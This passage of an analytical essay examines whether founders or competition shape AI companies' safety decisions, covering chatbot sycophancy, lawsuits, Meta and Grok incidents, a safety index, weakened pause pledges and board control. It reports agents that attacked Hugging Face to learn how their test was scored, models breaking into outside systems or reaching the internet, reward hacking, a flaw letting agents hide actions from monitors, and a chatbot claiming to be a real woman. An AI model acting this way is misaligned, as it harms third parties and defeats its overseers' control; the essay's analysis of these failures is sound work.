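The New York Times reported in November 2025 that people who tried the new version were more likely to return to ChatGPT each day, and that the team responsible for the model's tone had objected before the release. If that is right, the more flattering version scored better on OpenAI's measure of success. OpenAI's own account uses "we" throughout and does not identify who overruled the testers. That weekend, Altman publicly acknowledged that recent updates had made the model too flattering and promised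 to fix it.

The quick withdrawal gives some support to testing products on the public, since users exposed the fault within days. "You can't build the perfect product in a lab," the Microsoft vice president Yusuf Mehdi told Axios in 2023, as quoted in *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. But some of OpenAI's testers had noticed the fault before users did, and the company could have delayed the release to investigate. OpenAI has since promised to block a launch over this kind of behaviour even when the only evidence is testers' impressions.

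### The lawsuits over ChatGPT and young users

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI and Altman that August. They allege that ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, encouraged their son's plans and discouraged him from confiding in his family. They also blame the model's 2024 launch, which they say Altman brought forward to beat Google, leaving only a week for testing.

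OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. In its November 2025 reply to the court, it said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, that he had broken the terms of use by getting around its safeguards, and that he had been at risk before he began using it. Even if these claims are all true, other messages could still have made things worse.

Adam Raine died two weeks before the flattering update of 25 April, so that update, which is often blamed, played no part in his death. The link to the rushed tests of May 2024 is also weaker than it looks, because those tests were about catastrophes such as biological weapons. Another month of them would probably not have shown how the model treats a distressed teenager. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, but it would have needed a different kind of test to find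 that fault. The parents' argument is stronger if a later launch date would have given staff time to think of such a test.

Seven more suits followed in California in November 2025. Four concerned suicides, including that of a 17-year-old, and three concerned people who said ChatGPT had caused or worsened a mental breakdown. The state of Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026.

Courts will have difficulty with causation. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 percent of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning. That is about 1.2 million of the 800 million weekly users it reported then. In a group that large and vulnerable, some people would die whatever ChatGPT told them, so courts cannot infer the chatbot's role from the number of deaths. The full conversations are much better evidence, especially if they show the model discouraging someone from getting help.

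OpenAI added parental controls in September 2025 and later released ChatGPT for Teens. Tangermann (2026), in *ChatGPT for Teens Is an Immediate, Dismal Failure*, thought the teen version was unlikely to improve matters much, although he was relying on early impressions.

### Meta's rules on chatbots and children

In August 2025 Reuters revealed Meta's guidelines for staff and contractors on what its chatbots could say, a document of more than 200 pages. The guidelines allowed a bot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". They also set some limits, such as a ban on describing children under 13 as sexually desirable. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the document.

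Meta confirmed that the document was real and removed the passages after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the passages were mistaken and inconsistent with the company's policies. It is hard to see how several departments all missed a passage on such an obviously sensitive subject, even in a document that long. Meta had finished the safety work in this case, but the resulting rules permitted the harm.

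Reuters also reported on Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man with cognitive problems. A Meta chatbot had assured him that it was a real woman and invited him to visit. He fell on the way and later died. Meta declined to comment on his death. The document's rules on children didn't apply to him, but it also didn't require bots to tell users the truth.

The evidence about Mark Zuckerberg is unusually direct, although he and Meta dispute what it means. Reuters reported, citing two people, that in 2024 he scolded managers for being too cautious with chatbot companions and complained that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring. Documents from a lawsuit by the state of New Mexico, made public in January 2026, indicated that he had allowed minors to use the companions despite warnings from safety staff, according to Reuters, and that employees attributed the rejection of parental controls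 to him. They also indicated that he wanted to block explicit conversations with younger teenagers. Meta accused the state of selecting documents to give a misleading picture. None of this shows that Zuckerberg read or approved the passage about romantic talk with children.

After the Reuters report, Meta said it would train its bots not to discuss self-harm, suicide or eating disorders with teenagers, or to have romantic conversations with them. It announced parental controls that October and suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters in January 2026. Common Sense Media, an American group that reviews technology for families, had also tested Meta's chatbot. Fair Observer reports that the bot helped to plan self-harm and pretended to be a real person. The article is an opinion piece calling for new laws. It cites a survey in which 64 percent of Americans aged 13 to 17 had used chatbots,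 which suggests how many children such faults could reach.

### Grok's offensive posts

Musk announced in early July 2025 that xAI had improved Grok significantly. On 8 July, Grok's account on X, Musk's social network, praised Hitler, posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts and, four days later, apologised. It blamed a change, active for 16 hours, to the instructions Grok received with each request. The new text told Grok not to be afraid of offending politically correct people and to match the tone of the posts it was answering, so it copied extremists when it replied to them.

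xAI called this a fault in code separate from the underlying model, and Musk explained that Grok had been too eager to please users. The explanation is plausible, since a model that imitates the posts around it will sometimes imitate vile ones. But even a short trial on hostile posts would probably have exposed the problem, and xAI did not describe any such trial. It launched its next model, Grok 4, the day after the posts.

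The company did not say who wrote the instructions. In June, Musk had complained publicly that Grok was repeating the views of the traditional media and said he was working on it. Employees may well have been trying to give him what he wanted, but no published document shows that he ordered the wording.

According to Axios, OpenAI's lawyer suggested during Musk's lawsuit against the company that xAI had trained Grok on racist and sexist material. Musk replied that reading such material doesn't necessarily make anyone racist or sexist. That is a fair point about training data, but xAI attributed the July posts to Grok's instructions.

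### Grok's sexualised images

At the end of December 2025, X users discovered that Grok would edit a posted photograph of a woman to undress her or put her in a bikini. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The estimate came from a sample of 20,000 images, and the figure for children is based on about 100 of them. X had previously sued the group over its research and lost in the trial court, so neither is neutral about the other. Even if the estimate is several times too high, a very large number of people found sexual images of themselves that they had not agreed to.

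X limited image generation to paying subscribers on 9 January 2026, and within a week said it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothes. Musk wrote that he knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok, and that anyone who used it to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it. This puts the blame on users, who do deserve much of it, but punishing them comes after the victims have been harmed, and a photo editor that refuses such requests prevents that harm.

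Regulators in Britain, the European Union and California opened investigations that month, and Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. California's attorney general also ordered xAI to stop producing such images. An investigation doesn't establish guilt, but governments rarely act against one product in so many places at once.

Former xAI employees blamed the company's priorities. One told The Verge in February 2026 that safety was "a dead org" there, and another said Musk was trying to make the model "more unhinged" because he regarded safety as a form of censorship. The Washington Post reported that month that Musk had pushed staff to increase the time people spent with Grok, and that the safety team had only two or three members for most of 2025. Musk replied that safety was everyone's job at his companies. The former employees' accounts are consistent with each other and with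 what xAI released, though most of them spoke anonymously and people who leave a company unhappy may exaggerate.

### An order, a rival, a target or a mistake?

These cases had quite different causes, and in most of them nobody outside the company knows who made the crucial decision. Critics still tend to treat them all as evidence about founders.

| Case | Best-supported cause | Who decided, on the available evidence | What is still inference |
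|---|---|---|---|
| Uber's test car, 2018 | Error in managing known risks, made worse by a wish to run more cars | Uber's self-driving division, with no executive named | That Kalanick's habits survived his departure |
| GPT-4o launch, 2024 | A fixed launch date | OpenAI's leaders set the date, and Murati agreed the fallback plan | That Altman chose the date to beat Google |
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | User approval, and reportedly daily use | OpenAI names nobody | That pressure from Altman for growth decided it |
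| Meta's companions | The founder's instructions, according to documents whose meaning Meta disputes | Zuckerberg on minors' access, several departments on the written rules | That he knew of the passage on romantic talk |
| Grok's posts, 2025 | Error in new instructions | xAI names nobody | That staff were carrying out Musk's wishes |
| Grok's images, 2026 | A usage target and the founder's dislike of restrictions, according to former staff | Musk set the priorities, by their account | That he knew what the photo editor would do |

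The case against a founder's judgment is strongest at Meta. Employees there wrote down at the time that a decision was Zuckerberg's, and a court case later made their notes public, so the evidence doesn't come only from people with a grievance. The evidence at xAI points in a similar direction but comes mostly from anonymous former staff. Both founders hold unusual power over their companies, so an employee who disagreed had few people to appeal to.

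A founder's usage target can also have the same effect as a direct instruction. If a chief executive tells staff to increase the time people spend with a chatbot, they may make it flatter users or flirt with them without being ordered to, because they will find out for themselves what works. The chief executive may be sincerely surprised by the result. Usage targets therefore make it hard to tell whether a founder's character or commercial pressure is responsible, since the founder may have chosen the target out of a love of growth or to satisfy investors.

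The evidence for a race with rivals is weaker. The timing of the GPT-4o launch looks like more than a coincidence, but the claim that Altman moved it because of Google comes from a lawsuit. Competition may also have influenced OpenAI's February 2026 release of its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, which was part of an effort to regain its lead in AI coding, according to Fortune (2026). A watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety commitments, and therefore California's SB 53, by leaving out safeguards that its safety framework required for a model with such strong hacking abilities. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied with the law. If California pursues the complaint, the state could obtain internal records showing whether competition influenced the decision to release the model.

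In at least three of these cases, someone inside the company raised the right concern before the public learned of the problem. Miller warned Uber's executives about the cars, OpenAI's testers felt the new GPT-4o was off, and Meta's safety staff objected to giving minors access to the companions. More testing would have helped little unless the people who received these warnings were willing to act on them.

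## Do AI companies with different founders and owners make different safety decisions?

If a founder's character determines how careful an AI company is, companies under similar pressure should make different safety decisions, whereas if money and rivalry determine it, they should behave much the same whoever is in charge. The year 2026 is a reasonable test because all five frontier companies were competing with each other and most had the same kind of accident.

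The grades in this table come from the July 2026 edition of an index by the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI.

| Company | Leader | Main source of funds | Index grade (score) | Change to safety framework | Incidents in 2026 | Pauses and cancelled releases in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei | Outside investors | C+ (2.66) | Dropped its promise to pause alone | Models entered outside organisations' systems during tests | Held back Mythos, paused some training, delayed its next model |
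| OpenAI | Sam Altman | Outside investors | C (2.28) | Weakened its pause pledge | Attack on Hugging Face, Medicare breach | Paused training twice, shelved GPT-6.1 Astra |
| Google DeepMind | Demis Hassabis | Google's profits | C (2.01) | Weakened its pause pledge, covered more risks | A model entered outside systems during a test | None publicly known for safety reasons |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | Meta's profits | D+ (1.32) | Weakened its pause pledge, added detail on risks | A model entered outside systems during a test | Delayed a Muse model |
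| xAI | Elon Musk | Outside investors, now through SpaceX | F (0.65) | Updated, but with no link between danger thresholds and releases | Grok's sexualised images | None publicly known for safety reasons |

### How the AI Safety Index sets its grades

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on safety. Institute staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators from public documents and a 35-question survey, and sorted it into six areas, including risk assessment, governance and "existential safety", which covers plans for keeping control of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, gave each company a letter grade in the areas they knew best. They graded against a fixed standard rather than against the other companies, and each expert decided which evidence within an area mattered most.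 The institute converted the letters to numbers, from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+, averaged the experts' grades in each area, and then averaged the six areas.

Small differences in the scores mean little. OpenAI's 2.28 was 0.02 short of a C+, the grade it got in the previous edition, and Anthropic's 2.66 was 0.04 short of a B−. xAI's fall from a D to an F is a bigger change, but xAI also stopped answering the survey. Not answering counts against a company directly, because answering the survey is one of the 37 indicators, and it also gives the experts less information.

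The institute also advocates limits on AI development. In 2023 it published an open letter calling for a pause in AI training, and one of its indicators is whether a company has endorsed a 2025 statement against building superintelligence before scientists agree that it is safe. Its president, Max Tegmark, blamed the low grades in the previous edition on a lack of regulation, according to Fortune (2025). The institute can't verify what companies report about themselves, so a company that describes its precautions well may outscore one that takes more of them. The experts saw only evidence from up to 3 June 2026, so the grades don't reflect that summer's best-known break-in or most of the pauses.

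Even so, Anthropic and xAI are two full grade points apart, far too much for rounding to explain. The five companies' grades ranged from B for Anthropic to F for xAI in governance, which includes the treatment of whistleblowers, but only from D+ to F in existential safety. Leaders may have more freedom to differ when caution causes little delay. Protecting a whistleblower rarely delays a launch, whereas showing that people can control a very powerful model might delay it for years. The low grades in existential safety could also just mean that nobody has solved the scientific problem.

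A ranking based on how models behave looks somewhat different. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) describes tests by Gray Swan, a company that looks for weaknesses in AI systems. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic did best at avoiding reward hacking, which means cheating to get a high score instead of doing the task, and models from xAI and Google did badly. But Google's models did best at resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads. Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024, which is a reason for some caution about OpenAI's good result.

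### Four companies weaken the same promise

Anthropic is the best company to study for the effect of founders' character on safety decisions, because its founders left OpenAI out of concern about safety. In the original 2023 version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind their capabilities, regardless of what anyone else did.

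Anthropic dropped that promise in version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported at the time that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic now publishes safety roadmaps and risk reports instead. It argued that if one developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace and the world may end up less safe.

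The new rule closely resembles the racing model, in which the size of a leading team's lead limits how cautious it can be. Anthropic's argument could well be right, but any company in the race can make it. When competitors are only a few months apart, the condition for pausing may rarely be met, and Anthropic itself judges whether its lead is big enough.

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, and some of the four companies made their pledges depend on what competitors do. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers called this a "moving goalpost" and recommended that Anthropic restore its old commitment. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described the report as a sign that the voluntary system was weakening before governments had built a lasting alternative.

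This is strong evidence that rivalry drove the changes. Amodei and Zuckerberg have little in common, and their companies' finances are very different, yet both companies moved in the same direction. Part of the explanation may be more innocent, since companies wrote the early pledges before anyone knew how to measure the dangers that would trigger a pause. But that doesn't explain why the new conditions mention competitors.

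By the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had each started to back the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Hassabis had said he would support a pause. But all three would act only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time on terms everyone could verify.

Military work followed a similar course, with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gradually abandoning earlier bans on military uses of their models between 2024 and 2026. But Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use, because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract. The refusal cost the company money and wasn't forced by an accident, so it is a fairly good sign that the people in charge made a difference. The index's reviewers still criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements", including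 a reported link to an air strike on a school. Amodei said he didn't know how the military had used the system in such a strike, but that the use had not crossed Anthropic's limits because a person made the final decision.

### Break-ins during tests

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skills attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, although nobody had asked them to. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

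METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI was supposed to have isolated them from one another. About 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to find out how the test was scored. Oversight failed in two ways. The barriers between the agents did not hold, and OpenAI took a week to connect the attack with its own test.

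Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests dating back to April. Staff had misconfigured the tests, so the models could reach real targets. The company disclosed a fourth case in September. Models from Google and Meta also entered outside organisations' systems during tests that year. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the incidents at other companies, including his own, were similar to the Hugging Face attack but less severe. He urged every frontier company to act as if that attack had happened to it.

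Character is a poor explanation for a failure that four companies shared. Anthropic has the best grade in the index, but some of its tests had gone wrong about three months before it told the public. More likely, all four were testing much more capable agents behind barriers too weak for them. Competition may have left too little time to improve the barriers, although the published accounts don't establish that. xAI reported no such incident, but it may not have searched its records the way OpenAI did when it found the Medicare breach.

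### Who stopped, and for how long?

OpenAI and Anthropic both held back models or paused training in 2026, for different reasons and for very different lengths of time.

| What the company held back | What prompted it | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: general release of Mythos, from February | The model's ability to find security flaws | Ended in June |
| OpenAI: training aimed at products, in August | The Hugging Face attack | Ended after two weeks |
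| Anthropic: higher-risk training, in the summer | Its own test incidents | Lasted several weeks |
| OpenAI: training of its most capable models, from 20 September | A model's unauthorised internet access | Ended on 1 October |
| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Internal tests in which the model did not reliably keep to its authorised task | Shelved, according to a September report |
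| Anthropic: initial training of its next model, due in November | No incident, according to Amodei | In force until January at least |

OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The company blocked its training systems from accessing the internet and had teams of agents try to escape from them. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI says it fixed before it resumed training. METR and another evaluator, Redwood Research, separately reported several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems that they had found in a trial review earlier in the year. One of these could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the evaluators it had repaired everything that affected its working safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs, according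 to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. In May 2024, also under Altman, the company had launched GPT-4o on schedule after a single week of tests for catastrophic risks. Altman's temperament probably changed little between the two decisions, but the models had become more dangerous, OpenAI's agents had attacked another company, and politicians were watching. Comparing decisions under the same chief executive removes some of the differences that make Altman and Amodei hard to compare, and this comparison suggests that circumstances mattered a great deal.

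Anthropic's decisions also changed under the same leader. In the month it dropped its promise to pause, it was already holding back its Mythos model. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* reported that in April the company released the model only to a handful of trusted organisations. Amodei later estimated that the delay had probably used up a significant part of a lead of several months. A company can weaken its written rules and still act cautiously. But once a rule no longer requires a pause, the decision depends more on the leader's judgment, so the retreat from pledges may have made leaders' character more important.

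The delay Amodei announced on 30 November was to pretraining, the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. Anthropic moved the start from November to January, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people intend. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei considers six weeks "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that dozens of engineers moved from improving the models to working on safety, security and monitoring, and that more than 100 other employees were due to follow. Smaller research projects continued and will make up some of the lost time.

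Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* is sceptical of the delay. No outsider saw the original November date or will see the day training begins, and Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough. The company's share prospectus had already mentioned a delay of more than a month, and new versions of two models came out ten days before the shares began trading. These objections are fair, but the newsletter accepts that Anthropic probably did move something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

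The delay may also be cheaper than it sounds. At the earlier rough figure of $15 million for each day a new model is late, a six-week delay would cost about $630 million if it pushed the release back by the full six weeks. That is less than 4 percent of Anthropic's revenue in one quarter. The shares rose by about 7 percent on the morning of the announcement, but this is very weak evidence of what investors think of caution. They already knew about the delay from the prospectus, and a share index was adding the company that day, which forced some funds to buy.

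Anthropic also promised that for 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model in research to make future models more capable. Work on safety and security is exempt. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found the offer so inadequate that it left him nearly speechless. He assumed six more generations of models might be enough to reach an extremely dangerous level of capability, in which case the rule would add 84 days in total.

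Amodei wants Congress to impose a similar wait on every frontier company, but of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's own 14-day wait is less than a quarter as long. The 14-day rule is an experiment, which may explain some of the difference, but much of it probably reflects how long he thinks Anthropic can wait alone, given its competition. If so, the race strongly affects even a leader who says he wants to slow down.

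### How the other leaders responded to Amodei

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. The essay links to the *Pacing the Frontier* open letter, which its title echoes. He gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, which he thought had sped up progress since the summer. The second was the Hugging Face attack, which he saw as a sign of what a more capable group of agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

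He proposed three steps:

1. Independent evaluators should work inside each frontier company with the same kind of access as employees.
2. Companies in democratic countries should agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with help from governments where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments should try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step of its CEO's three-step plan without waiting for other companies. Altman replied, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Musk wrote "Dario is right". He later added that research was unlikely to slow, but companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For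 AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Hassabis also supported the proposal, according to the commentator Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Zuckerberg, who trusts customers to keep companies careful, saw no need for an industry-wide slowdown.

These replies partly fit the leaders' known opinions, but they also fit their companies' positions in the race. Alberto thought Anthropic and OpenAI were well ahead of everyone else, and a leading company loses less from a general slowdown than one trying to catch up. The two leading companies made a definite commitment, while Musk offered approval and Zuckerberg objected. Hassabis fits this explanation less well because he supported the proposal even though his company was further behind, but a company gives up little by expressing support.

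On 30 November, hours after Amodei announced Anthropic's delay, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reported that OpenAI also wanted common standards, so that companies that take longer to test their systems don't lose out to faster ones. OpenAI said its own September pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage. Altman and Amodei, rivals for years, described almost the same problem.

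In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) gives a different explanation for why companies grow alike. He describes a "Race to the Top", in which a company adopts a good practice and its competitors copy it to avoid losing staff. When someone accepts a job at Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He claims that after a few candidates have done this, those companies nearly always take more interest in the practice.

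If he is right, one careful founder could have changed the whole industry, so similar behaviour across companies is not evidence that leaders don't matter. Altman's promise about evaluators came so soon after Amodei's that imitation is plausible. But Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's strategy also encourages others to race towards superintelligence. He adds that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given evaluators the full access it promised, partly because both have trade secrets to protect.

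Government pressure will soon make the companies' behaviour even harder to interpret. All five signed a voluntary White House accord in September that covered internal controls and outside auditors. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire the auditors. If every company has an auditor by January, that won't show which leaders wanted one.

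### Do Google and Meta behave differently from investor-funded companies?

If the need to impress investors makes companies careless, Google and Meta should be more careful than Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, because they can pay for most of their AI work from profits. But their index scores are slightly worse on average, at 1.67 compared with 1.86. The differences within each group are much larger. Anthropic and xAI both depended on outside money, yet one scored highest of the five and the other lowest.

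The pauses don't fit the theory either. Nearly all the restraint that companies announced in 2026 came from Anthropic and OpenAI. Meta's delay of Muse is the only known case at a self-funded company, and the stated reasons for it come from Zuckerberg. Google and Meta weakened their pledges to pause, as the investor-funded companies did.

Self-funding may have made so little difference for several reasons. Google and Meta still have shareholders, and they compete for the same customers and researchers as everyone else. Anthropic and OpenAI had the most capable models for much of the year, so they also had the most dangerous ones to hold back. Companies seeking investment may also have more reason to announce their caution, whereas Google could delay a model for a month without outsiders knowing.

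A company that doesn't need investors' money is not necessarily more patient, at least while it is still competing for the lead. The wide gap between Anthropic and xAI is better evidence that leaders matter, because both companies had wealthy backers and strong competitors. Musk's priorities, as former employees described them, are consistent with xAI's low grade. The comparison is imperfect, though, because Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, which may insist on reliable models, while Grok reaches many of its users through a social network, where outrageous posts attract attention.

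### Why five companies can't settle the question

Amodei runs the company with the highest grade, but he also chose colleagues who shared his worries, sells to cautious customers and had just raised a very large sum when he announced the November delay. Any of these could make a company more careful. Researchers could learn something from how a company's decisions changed under a new leader, but so far all five companies have kept the same leaders throughout the relevant period.

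Counting pauses doesn't help much either, because a pause can be a sign of care or of earlier carelessness. OpenAI stopped training in September because one of its models had got onto the internet. A company with better barriers might not have needed to stop, yet a count of pauses would make OpenAI look like one of the most cautious companies in the industry. Most of the pauses also came after the break-ins had alarmed the public, when almost any chief executive might have slowed down.

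Decisions that were not prompted by a public incident are better evidence, and most of the known ones were Anthropic's. It held back Mythos months before the Hugging Face attack became public, refused the Pentagon's terms and, by Amodei's account, delayed its next model as a precaution. But it also dropped a pledge and kept releasing models. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a company that sometimes makes substantial sacrifices to do the right thing and at other times is deeply disappointing.

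A harder test could come in January, when Anthropic has to decide whether to begin the training it postponed. Amodei has said he will extend the delay if the security work is not good enough. If a competitor has pulled ahead by then and he still waits, it will be hard to explain the decision by money or rivalry.

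## Who can overrule the founder of an AI company?

Amodei will have the most influence over whether Anthropic starts its postponed training in January, but the board could dismiss him over that decision. Four of the seven directors are enough to do so, and an outside trust chooses four of the seven. Nobody has that power over Zuckerberg at Meta. A founder's recklessness affects safety much less when other people have the votes to overrule the founder.

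Suppose the chief executive of a frontier AI company wants to release a model that the safety staff have warned in writing is too dangerous. Shareholders don't vote on product releases, so to stop the release the staff need someone who can give the chief executive an order, or a board willing to dismiss him.

| Company | Who must agree to the release | Who could refuse | Who would find out about the objection |
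|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Zuckerberg and his executives | The directors, but Zuckerberg can replace them | Senior staff, and directors if somebody tells them |
| xAI | Musk and his executives | SpaceX's directors, but Musk dominates the shareholder vote | Senior staff, and directors if somebody tells them |
| Google DeepMind | Hassabis and Google's management | Google's chief executive and the board of its parent, Alphabet | Google's internal reviewers and senior executives |
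| OpenAI | Altman and his executives | The safety committee of the non-profit that controls OpenAI | The committee, if it receives the test results |
| Anthropic | Amodei and his executives | A majority of the board | The board's safety and risk committee, if somebody tells it |

### Meta and xAI

Zuckerberg controls Meta through super-voting shares, which have ten votes each, while ordinary shares have one. At that ratio, a founder who owns just over one share in eleven can outvote all the other shareholders combined. In 2025 Zuckerberg owned roughly 13 percent of Meta and had about 61 percent of the votes.

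Meta's directors could lawfully tell Mark Zuckerberg to hold back a model, or dismiss him. He could then vote them out and choose directors who agreed with him. A director who opposed the release could still embarrass the company by resigning publicly, but only if the director had heard about a staff member's objection in time. California's SB 53 requires large developers to pass anonymous staff reports to their directors at least once a quarter, which is too slow for a launch a week away.

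Musk's position is similar. Before SpaceX sold shares to the public, he held more than three-quarters of the votes, according to its filings with the US communications regulator. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reports that the sale concentrated power with him. xAI began as a public benefit corporation, the legal form that commits Anthropic's directors to a public purpose as well as profit, but it had given up that status by May 2024. The directors who could now object to a Grok release also oversee rockets and satellites, so they may know less about the model than the directors of a company that only develops AI.

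### Google DeepMind

Alphabet owns Google DeepMind outright, so Sundar Pichai, who runs both Alphabet and Google, can overrule or replace DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, no longer run the company, but in 2025 they still held a little over half of Alphabet's votes between them, through shares with ten votes each.

A company that can restrain a reckless founder can usually overrule a careful one too. If Hassabis wanted to release the model, the safety staff could appeal to several people above him. But if he agreed with the staff and Pichai wanted to launch, Hassabis would have no legal means of stopping the launch. DeepMind's founders spent years asking Google for more independence, including a legal structure like those non-profits use, but The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had refused.

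### OpenAI

OpenAI has the most explicit power to stop a release. In October 2025 it turned its business into a public benefit corporation. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owned about 26 percent of the new company, slightly less than Microsoft. But the Foundation alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California could have gone to court to stop OpenAI's restructuring, and they used that power to set conditions. On questions of safety and security, OpenAI's directors must consider only its mission, not shareholders' returns. The OpenAI Foundation's safety and security committee can demand changes to a model or halt its release, even when OpenAI's own safety framework would allow it. OpenAI must also give the attorneys general advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

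Zico Kolter chairs the committee. The conditions keep him off the company's board but let him attend its meetings and see the information its directors receive. When the arrangement began, everyone else on the Foundation's board, including Altman, was also a director of the company. The conditions gave the Foundation a year to have at least one director besides Kolter who was not on the company's board.

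Staff who objected to the disputed model would need to convince this committee, which Altman could not lawfully overrule. The committee is not publicly known to have stopped a release that Altman wanted. Its members also know from his failed dismissal in 2023 that staff and investors can undo a lawful decision. But delaying one model is a much smaller step than firing the chief executive, and employees are less likely to threaten to resign over it. The greater danger is that the committee hears a softened version of the objection, or hears it after the launch.

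### Anthropic

Anthropic divides control between its founders and a trust, a structure it calls "novel" in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public. The company created five classes of share.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a single share that elects four of Anthropic's seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. The seven co-founders together control another share, which carries 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining three directors. That percentage doesn't fall when the company issues more shares, whereas Zuckerberg's would fall if he sold enough of his stock.

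Amodei can't direct the founders' share alone. Each founder has one vote on how to use it, so the other six could outvote him. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that if no majority agrees, the share generally follows the public shareholders' vote. The seven founders left OpenAI together and have stayed together since, so they may not disagree very often, but this is still weaker founder control than Zuckerberg's.

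The trust cannot directly dismiss Amodei (NDTV Profit, *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*), and it has no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). To stop the disputed model, the trustees would have to persuade or replace the directors they had chosen, and the directors would then have to order Amodei to stop it.

If the other three directors supported Amodei, all four of the trust's directors would have to agree to stop the release. If the safety staff had an 80 percent chance of convincing each of them, independently of the others, the chance of convincing all four would be only 41 percent (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Real directors would talk to each other, so the true figure could be higher or lower, but one doubtful director would be enough to let the release go ahead. The trustees could replace that director,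 although perhaps not within a week.

The board has a safety and risk committee, which would be the natural place for staff to take their objection. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) names its members as Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan has experience deciding whether a product is safe enough to sell, but neither man is an AI researcher. Nor are the four serving trustees, who come from global health, national security, central banking and physics. Zvi thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance, not for AI safety. Such a body may be enough to deal with a chief executive who hides information, but it is less reassuring if the trustees have to choose between two technical accounts of what a model might do.

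### How could Anthropic's trust lose its power?

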